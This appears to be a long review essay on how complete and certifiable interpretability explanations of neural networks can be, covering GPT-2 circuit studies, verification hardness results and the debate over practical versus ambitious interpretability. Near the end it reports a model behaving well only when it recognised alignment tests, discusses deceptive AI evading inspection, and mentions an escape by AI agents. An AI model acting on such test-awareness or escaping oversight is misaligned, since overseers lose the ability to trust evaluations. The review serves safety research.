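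Scoring components one at a time may miss two that do the same job, because each can cover for the other. This is roughly what happens in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of the network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with a different setup, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

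The usual scores can rank the backups above the heads they stand in for. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the main name movers. They then held various later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate for a removal. With those components fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

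Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component separately in an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. They construct a case in which the two have identical measurements until someone removes the main component. Their method therefore measures each attention head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows.

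For the name task, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged network. But the researchers had to specify which main heads to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit roughly halved the incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24.

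### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backups are one case of a wider problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* using AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each contributes separately.

Whether a method finds a gate depends on whether it uses noising or denoising. In noising, researchers run the model on a normal prompt but replace one component's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. If the answer changes, the component matters. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one component's normal value, and see whether the right answer returns.

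| Gate | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Finds every input | Finds some inputs or none |
| OR | Finds some inputs or none | Finds every input |
| ADDER | Finds every input | Finds every input |

If an OR gate has inputs A and B, corrupting A alone doesn't change the answer because B still works, so a search that starts with A and deletes unimportant parts as it goes will delete A. Corrupting B then ruins the answer, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Denoising, which restores parts of a corrupted network, finds both inputs because restoring either one brings the answer back. An AND gate causes the opposite problem. Denoising can miss its inputs, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted.

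Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three such methods and tested them on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the name task. At the same size, the new circuits were about as faithful as the old ones, but removing them damaged the model more. The new circuits also varied less from run to run. With one method and circuits of 5,000 connections for the name task, two circuits found by noising alone differed in about 510 more places, on average, than two found by both noising and denoising. In the name-task circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

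The division into gates is an idealisation, and it works properly only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. Chen and colleagues also concede that their contribution is largely theoretical, because the new circuits are no more faithful than the old ones.

Preferring small circuits makes omissions more likely. A faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so a method that rewards smallness favors dropping the others. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same weakness in a technique that divides up a network's weights instead of its heads. In a toy model with deliberate redundancy, the technique missed many of the duplicated parts.

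### Measuring what is left after removing the circuit

Since nobody can check every subset, many researchers now use a simpler test of completeness. They remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the score as

(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A perfect score is 0, which means that removing the circuit does as much harm as removing everything.

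Circuits often do well on this test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports results for 75 circuits in the Pythia family of language models. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also repeated the search after removing a circuit, to look for a backup, and in four models found no compact circuit that could take over. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections or active on different data.

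A circuit can get a perfect score of 0 on the removal test and still be incomplete. Removing one input of an AND gate disables the whole gate, so a circuit can omit the other inputs without changing its score. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and compared them with circuits people had found earlier. The program found seven of the eight known components for completing acronyms and 11 of the 12 for subject-verb agreement, yet removing either incomplete circuit wiped out the corresponding behaviour.

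The test can also give a good score to the wrong components. If a circuit includes parts that the model needs for every task, removing it will destroy the behaviour and many others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) reports that, for the name circuit, replacing the circuit's activations with values from altered prompts did more damage than replacing the entire model's. Setting the activations to zero instead removed this anomaly, so the removal score depends partly on what researchers substitute for the removed parts.

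### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores depend on the same choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions behind every such score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same decisions.

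Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit. The original method had given it a faithfulness of 87%. Under other reasonable methods, the figure rose above 100% or fell below zero. A negative figure means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one. When they used the method that best matched the original description of the circuit, which specifies particular connections at particular positions, the median was well above 100%.

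The score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. If researchers average first, the circuit recovers 3.3/4.1, or 80%. If they divide first, it recovers 75% on one prompt and 300% on the other, for an average of 188%. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% was an average, and the circuit did not match the model closely on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

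Knowing a model's true algorithm doesn't always settle which connections belong in a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from written code, so the true algorithm was known. In one of them, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. If researchers set that connection to zero, the model fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If they replace its value with one from another input, nothing changes, so it doesn't belong. Both answers are right, because the first test counts working out where each token is as part of the task, while the second takes the positions as given. Researchers who claim that a circuit is complete therefore have to specify which ablation they used, as well as which prompts.

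### Statistical tests of well-known circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced these scores with formal tests that a circuit can pass or fail. They applied three strict ones to six circuits, two of which came from compiled transformers:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should carry no information about the full model's performance.
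- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added at random.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The name circuit failed all three, as did a circuit GPT-2 uses to complete dates such as "from 1973 to 19" with a later year. An induction circuit in a toy model passed the independence and minimality tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the date circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that every head in the name circuit has some effect, since a head can matter even if several of its connections don't.

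The circuits were far from arbitrary, however. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. In the tests of equivalence and independence, a failure is easier to trust than a pass, because a circuit can pass simply because there are too few data to reveal a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

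### Several incompatible circuits

A network may contain many circuits with perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE). The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity.

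As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number but left many. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These circuits passed a test of faithfulness, but a test that removed subsets would probably eliminate many of them. Some of the 85 presumably also contain others, but choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, because several explanations can serve equally well. They studied toy networks and note that large language models might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to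 disappear with size should have to show why. The result means that an inspector cannot treat a circuit's faithfulness as evidence that the components outside it are idle.

### Certifying a circuit with a verifier

All the tests so far use a finite number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) argue in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a formal verifier can sometimes cover infinitely many by proving that a property holds throughout a region of inputs.

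Verifiers normally check one network at a time, whereas faithfulness is a relation between a circuit and the network that contains it. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the two in a paired encoding. They make a copy of the network in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, and connect the copy and the original to the same input. The result is a single larger network with two sets of outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that

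‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where δ is the largest difference that the researchers will tolerate. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images, so it includes every slight change to their pixels.

A second version deals with the choice of ablation. The circuit processes a chosen image, while its missing components take the values they have when the original network processes some other input from the region. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's normal output for all such values. This resembles a pessimal ablation limited to values that the network can produce in that region.

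To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the result still passes the test. They compared two tests, one that checks sampled inputs and one that requires a proof, on four standard collections of images:

| Images | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, certified | Average components, sampled | Average components, certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout |
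|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 0.01 s | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Every certified circuit was guaranteed to hold throughout its region, because the search rejected any removal that the verifier could not prove safe. The sampled circuits had passed on every input the researchers tried, yet in more than half the cases a slight change to an image could push them outside the tolerance. The certified circuits needed only a few more components, or sometimes less than one more on average, so sampling had missed small but necessary parts.

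The results for replacement values were similar. Circuits found by setting the missing components to zero, or to their averages, held for all values in the region in 33% to 63% of cases. Certifying a circuit for the CIFAR-10 network took about 90 minutes.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This deals with the randomness that Chen and colleagues observed, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a search could reliably return the same incomplete circuit.

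### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network of six components. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network combines all six by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input.

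| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why it isn't enough to remove components one at a time. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone makes the circuit fail, but removing both leaves it working, because the two only cancel each other out.

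The search described above is sure to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property. Adding negative name movers lowers the score, and Shi and colleagues saw the name circuit's faithfulness rise and fall as they removed connections. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds, under certain conditions, when the verifier certifies a circuit for both input changes and replacement values.

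Finding the smallest faithful circuit is computationally hard, but the researchers can calculate a lower limit on its size. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The two inputs of an OR gate form such a group, so this search also reveals backups. In the experiments, the search covered groups of up to three components. A similar search for GPT-2's three name movers and eight backups might have to consider groups of 11 heads, and there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose 11 of the model's 144 heads.

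The toy network also exposes a gap in the original completeness test. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no component in common, yet both pass that test perfectly, on every input and for every subset K, because removing a component from an XOR has the same effect whatever else is present. If a tester removes v₂, both the second circuit and the full network are left with x₁ XOR x₂. The test removes only components on the list, so it can't detect unlisted components whose effects cancel out. Effects in real networks rarely cancel so exactly, but the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 do have opposing effects.

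### One behaviour, near chosen inputs

A certificate from Hadad and colleagues limits how far a circuit's outputs can differ from the network's, whatever the omitted components do, which makes it closer to a compact proof than to a list of mechanisms. It doesn't establish that the circuit includes every component the network uses. A circuit with only one input of an OR gate can be faithful throughout a region, and a search for small circuits will select it over one with both inputs.

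The limit applies only within the certified region. Suppose a network that reads traffic signs has a component that reacts to a particular yellow sticker. If no image in the region contains anything like the sticker, the component stays inactive. The search can then remove it from the circuit, and the certificate will still be correct. Larger neighbourhoods would help only if they included the sticker, and they are harder to verify. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models even for small regions.

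A small change to a prompt can make a network behave in ways that the description of its circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues knew that the name circuit relies on detecting repeated names, so they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Understanding the circuit had helped the researchers find this failure. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' account of the circuit did not cover.

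Like a proof about accuracy, a certified circuit also covers only the behaviour that somebody chose in advance.

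## The case that no general guarantee exists

Every guarantee described so far covers a small network, a chosen set of inputs or a property that somebody stated in advance. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do much better. Theorists argue that no efficient algorithm can verify every network, and that for some systems no algorithm can do it. Some interpretability researchers reach a similar conclusion because their tools keep missing things.

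### How a logic formula becomes a network

The theoretical argument usually starts from a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that a standard verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Agarwal recounts in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one of them would yield a fast algorithm for them all. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

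One NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of TRUE and FALSE for each variable satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". To show that verification is at least as hard, it is enough to turn any such formula into a network. Here is a simple way to do it, which is not Katz and colleagues' own:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for TRUE and 0 for FALSE. "Not C" becomes 1 − c.
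2. Each clause becomes a neuron that computes a shortfall. For "A or B or not C" this is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if any of them is true.
3. Setting every input to 0.5 would make all the shortfalls zero, so the network also needs a penalty for in-between values. Two neurons per input compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1.
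4. The output is the sum of all the shortfalls and penalties.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs exactly 0 for that assignment. If none does, the output is at least 1 for every input, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Each of that clause's three parts must have rounded down to 0, and the amount each part lost equals its penalty. The clause's shortfall is at least 1 minus those three amounts, so the shortfall and the three penalties add up to at least 1.

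A verifier that could always prove or refute the claim "the output is always at least 0.5" would solve 3-SAT. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network of only 300 neurons, but the formula has 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 10¹⁵.

It is easier to show that a network violates a property than to show that it has the property. One satisfying assignment is enough to show a violation, and anybody can check it by running the network once. To show that the network has the property, someone must rule out every assignment, and nobody knows a form of short proof that always works. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, some networks have properties that no short proof can establish, however well people understand the networks.

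Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even networks with few inputs are hard to verify. They start from a problem about graphs. For example, given ten teams of people and a record of who knows whom, can you pick one person from each team so that all ten know each other?

Their network has ten inputs, one for each team. Each person has a number, chosen so that the sum of two people's numbers identifies the pair. The output gains up to one point for each input that matches a member of its team, and up to one for each pair of inputs whose sum matches two people who know each other. With ten inputs and 45 pairs, the highest possible output is 55. The output can reach 55 if a suitable group exists, and otherwise never exceeds 54. The network needs only three neurons for each person and three for each pair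 who know each other.

The obvious way to verify such a network is to divide the input space into regions in which the network behaves linearly, then check each region. For a network with n neurons in one hidden layer and d inputs, the work grows roughly as nᵈ. With 1,000 neurons, there are about a million regions for two inputs and about 10³⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n. They also prove that estimating the network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

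### Hard problems with easy cases

These theorems concern algorithms that must work for every network, including networks built to encode logic puzzles. They don't establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained network. For example, one sentence is enough to prove that a network ending in a ReLU never outputs a negative number, whatever its input or weights. The cubic proof for the networks that pick the largest number is a less trivial example. It certified most of the sequences with little computation, even though verification is NP-complete in general.

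Froese and colleagues describe their results as worst-case and say that further assumptions about a network's structure might make verification tractable. Their example is input-convex networks, whose output curves upwards in every direction. For these networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute one standard measure of sensitivity to input changes.

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness therefore rules out a verifier that is fast for all networks. It doesn't rule out a short certificate for a particular network, but it gives no reason to expect that a trained language model is one of the easy cases. ARC's objection to proofs, that noise makes the bounds useless, is more relevant to that question because it concerns networks that training produces.

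### Searching for circuits

Finding a circuit is hard in the same sense. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned circuit researchers' questions into precise computational problems and classified them. They studied multilayer networks and treated each neuron as a component. The table shows some of their results. The first column of results is for circuits that have to match the network only on given inputs, and the second is for circuits that have to match it on every possible input.

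| Task | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any few neurons from a chosen set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
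| Find a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |

coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a "no", rather than a "yes", is easy to check. Most researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than either. Its problems have two layers, such as whether some single circuit works for every input. The difference matters in practice because software for NP-complete problems often succeeds on large cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on given inputs into a form this software accepts, but that they know of no efficient translation for the version that covers all inputs.

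These tasks remain hard when the network is shallower, and usually when an approximate answer is acceptable. For most of them, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also ruled out schemes that can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer by running longer. Three kinds of algorithm that rely on chance were ruled out as well.

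The last row of the table, the quasi-minimal grade from Hadad and colleagues' list, describes the kind of circuit that researchers can find efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the usual search, which deletes one component at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. They think this explains why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

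The fourth row is the closest to a test for missing backups. An algorithm can handle this task if the chosen set is small, because the work grows exponentially only with the size of that set. A set of 20 components has about a million combinations to remove. But to show that everything outside a circuit is idle, an inspector has to include all of it in the set. For GPT-2's name circuit, that means 118 attention heads, which have about 3 × 10³⁵ combinations, and the answer would hold for only one prompt.

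Trained networks might have a structure that makes these searches easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far speaks against it, since existing methods give inconsistent results. That evidence is weaker than their theorems, since a method may fail on a network because the problem is hard there or because the method is poor. Hadad and colleagues did certify circuits for small image networks.

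### An impossibility theorem for alignment

Agarwal makes the most general argument, which concerns procedures that label AI systems as aligned or unaligned. Such a procedure is sound if it never approves an unaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

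The argument requires that alignment have a mathematical definition and depend only on a system's outputs. The systems must be able to express a wide range of computations. For any finite set of tests, there must also be two systems that give the same answers even though only one is aligned.

The first obstacle, which Agarwal calls the semantic barrier, is that a procedure that is both sound and complete has to decide whether a property holds for every input. This is NP-hard for ReLU networks and impossible for systems that can run any program. The second, the statistical barrier, is that a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it hasn't tested.

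Agarwal illustrates both barriers with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ may be at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. If a tester tries none of those inputs, the systems look identical, and a sound procedure has to reject both, including the aligned one. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, so more testing can shrink the gaps but never removes them.

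The statistical barrier, however, applies only to testers. The proof assumes the procedure learns about a system only by running it on inputs. Someone who can read the weights sees θ directly and needs no tests. Even a tester can do well in this example by using what is known about the system. If the input 0.05 gives an output of 1, the threshold must be below 0.05 and the system is aligned. That one test settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this in the lower bound by fixing the tests first and choosing the definition of "aligned" afterwards.

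This also undermines the claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. But in that case a fast algorithm could verify a ReLU network from its weights, without inferring anything from samples. For an inspector of a ReLU network, the impossibility result therefore rests only on NP-hardness.

Agarwal also tested whether a trained network with two inputs and 32 neurons had an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound method, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. This shows the limits of that method rather than of verification in general, because 32 neurons can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and a computer could check them all exactly in a moment.

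A guarantee about one network doesn't require a complete procedure in Agarwal's sense. A verifier that returns no verdict on many safe networks is still useful if its approvals are reliable, because developers can limit themselves to the networks it approves. Agarwal accepts this and lists sound, fast verification over a limited set of inputs as achievable. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three qualities it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

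### Systems that can run any program

Many NP-hard problems can be solved by an algorithm, though it may be slow, but an undecidable problem has no algorithm that always gives the right answer. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

No general method can decide whether a program will ever finish, and the same is true of many other questions about behaviour. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print a password. We could then take any program that prints nothing and add a final line that prints the password once the rest has finished. The checker's answer would show whether the original program ever finishes, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that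 some programs have and others lack.

The theorem applies only to systems with unlimited memory or working space. Researchers have proved that some versions of the transformer can run any program under these conditions. Agarwal concedes that the language models in use have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is NP-hardness.

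A model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible prompts, so verification is decidable, since a computer could in principle check them all. This is little help in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow about 10^470,000 prompts.

An agent that writes notes to files and reads them later isn't limited to its context window. With unlimited storage, a suitable network could carry out computations of any length, and Rice's theorem would apply to such agents. Real storage is finite, but one gigabyte has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so a proof that relied on checking every state would be infeasible.

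Rice's theorem still doesn't imply that any particular agent is unverifiable. Suppose an agent can act only through a gate that permits three harmless commands. A short proof about the gate then covers every computation the agent might perform. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed how hard it is to ensure that the gate is the only way out.

This is roughly how supporters of guaranteed safe AI respond to the impossibility results. In the version David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, developers need a model of the world, a formal statement of what is safe, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets that statement in that model. The verifier doesn't have to work for arbitrary systems, because developers design their system so that it can come with a proof and don't use it without one. That avoids both undecidability and worst-case hardness, but leaves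 open whether a system with a proof can be as capable as one without. The proof's value also depends on how accurate the model of the world is and how well the formal statement captures safety.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results about the difficulty of verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis with algorithms that AI models had found. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the formula's satisfying assignments, which is a harder task.

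The refutation affects the work described here unevenly:

- Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to show that checking every region is essentially the fastest way to verify a network with few inputs. That conclusion no longer has any support, so much faster methods may exist. Their proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness did not use the hypothesis and still hold.
- Adolfi and colleagues state their results in terms of complexity classes, such as NP and W[1], rather than running times. These classifications remain valid.
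- Agarwal relies on P ≠ NP and Rice's theorem, so the refutation leaves that argument as it was.

However, W[1]-hardness is somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be. It shows that a problem is hard only if the class W[1] contains problems without efficient algorithms of a certain type. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that it does. This may still be true, but researchers have lost one reason to believe it.

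P versus NP remains open, because an algorithm can be faster than 2ⁿ and still far slower than any polynomial. The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm uses anything better than exhaustive search. The better of its two versions needs a formula with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula, let alone a network made from it.

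The episode is also a reason for caution about arguments from hardness. Many computer scientists had treated the hypothesis as a safe assumption for decades. A claim that nobody can ever verify large networks efficiently could also be refuted if it depends on an unproved conjecture.

### One fallible signal among several

The argument from practice doesn't depend on any conjecture about algorithms. It is a response to a hope Dario Amodei expressed in an essay on the urgency of interpretability. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At present, people learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works.

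Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda agrees that tests of outputs are unreliable, but argues that interpretability can't provide the rigour people demand of those tests either.

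Nanda's reasons are mostly familiar from the circuit experiments. Tools for reading activations make errors and omit things. Researchers have no independent record of what a large model computes, so they can't measure how complete their account is. Models also seem to contain a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

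To show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, a researcher must know how much of the model they need to understand. Nanda asks whether the answer is 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Even 99.99% could leave a lot unexplained, since 0.01% of a network with 100 billion weights is 10 million weights, and ARC has not yet fully explained a network with 432. A search that finds deception can be strong evidence that it exists, but Nanda thinks finding nothing is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

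He therefore recommends using interpretability together with other safeguards, such as reading a model's written reasoning or setting traps for it. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If both checks miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Interpretability is valuable alongside tests of outputs because it tends to fail for different reasons, but nobody can calculate the combined miss rate without knowing how the failures overlap.

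Nanda's claim concerns the methods that human researchers are likely to develop, and he doesn't present it as a theorem. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he adds that he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee the absence of deception either.

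A reader of the essay proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. They would not need a bound on the unexplained remainder, because they would have deleted it, along with any deceptive mechanism it contained. Others replied that existing explanations cover much less, perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces they try to explain. Another objection was that something harmful might survive in the part that people believe they understand, for example in the exact values of numbers whose general meaning they know. The proposal would work only with a strict definition of understanding, and only if the reduced model were still good enough to use.

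### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up the aim of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by progress on ambitious work, including its own. The team now chooses practical problems, tries the simplest method first, and judges success by measurable results.

The statement lists several obstacles to a near-complete account of a network. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, sometimes across layers. When researchers remove a component, others compensate for it, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into readable features, leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning that include random choices and calls to outside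 tools, so an account of how they produce one token explains only a small part of what they do.

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

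The researchers discovered that the tests were misleading without needing a full explanation. But this kind of success isn't a guarantee. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the model could misbehave more than 8% of the time if it didn't recognize them at all. The team doesn't claim otherwise. It says that it can't rule out success for more ambitious goals and regards them as one bet among several.

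### The reply from those who want full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects full understanding to be more durable, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model is about to break it.

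Gao argues that ambitious work does have measurable goals. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanation, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests. He takes this as a sign that the field can improve a lot before it runs out of useful measures.

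As evidence of progress, Gao cites models that his team trained to have very few connections. The attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity in the new models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test was also slightly stricter, because it replaced values in the rest of the model with averages over all its training text rather than over similar prompts. But these models were designed to be readable. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, and his next goal is a readable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018.

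Some readers of the DeepMind statement objected to its whole approach to research. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful, and that a field that demands practical results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Another answered that most progress comes from small steps. A later critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that interpretability researchers who compete on practical tasks will keep whatever methods score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

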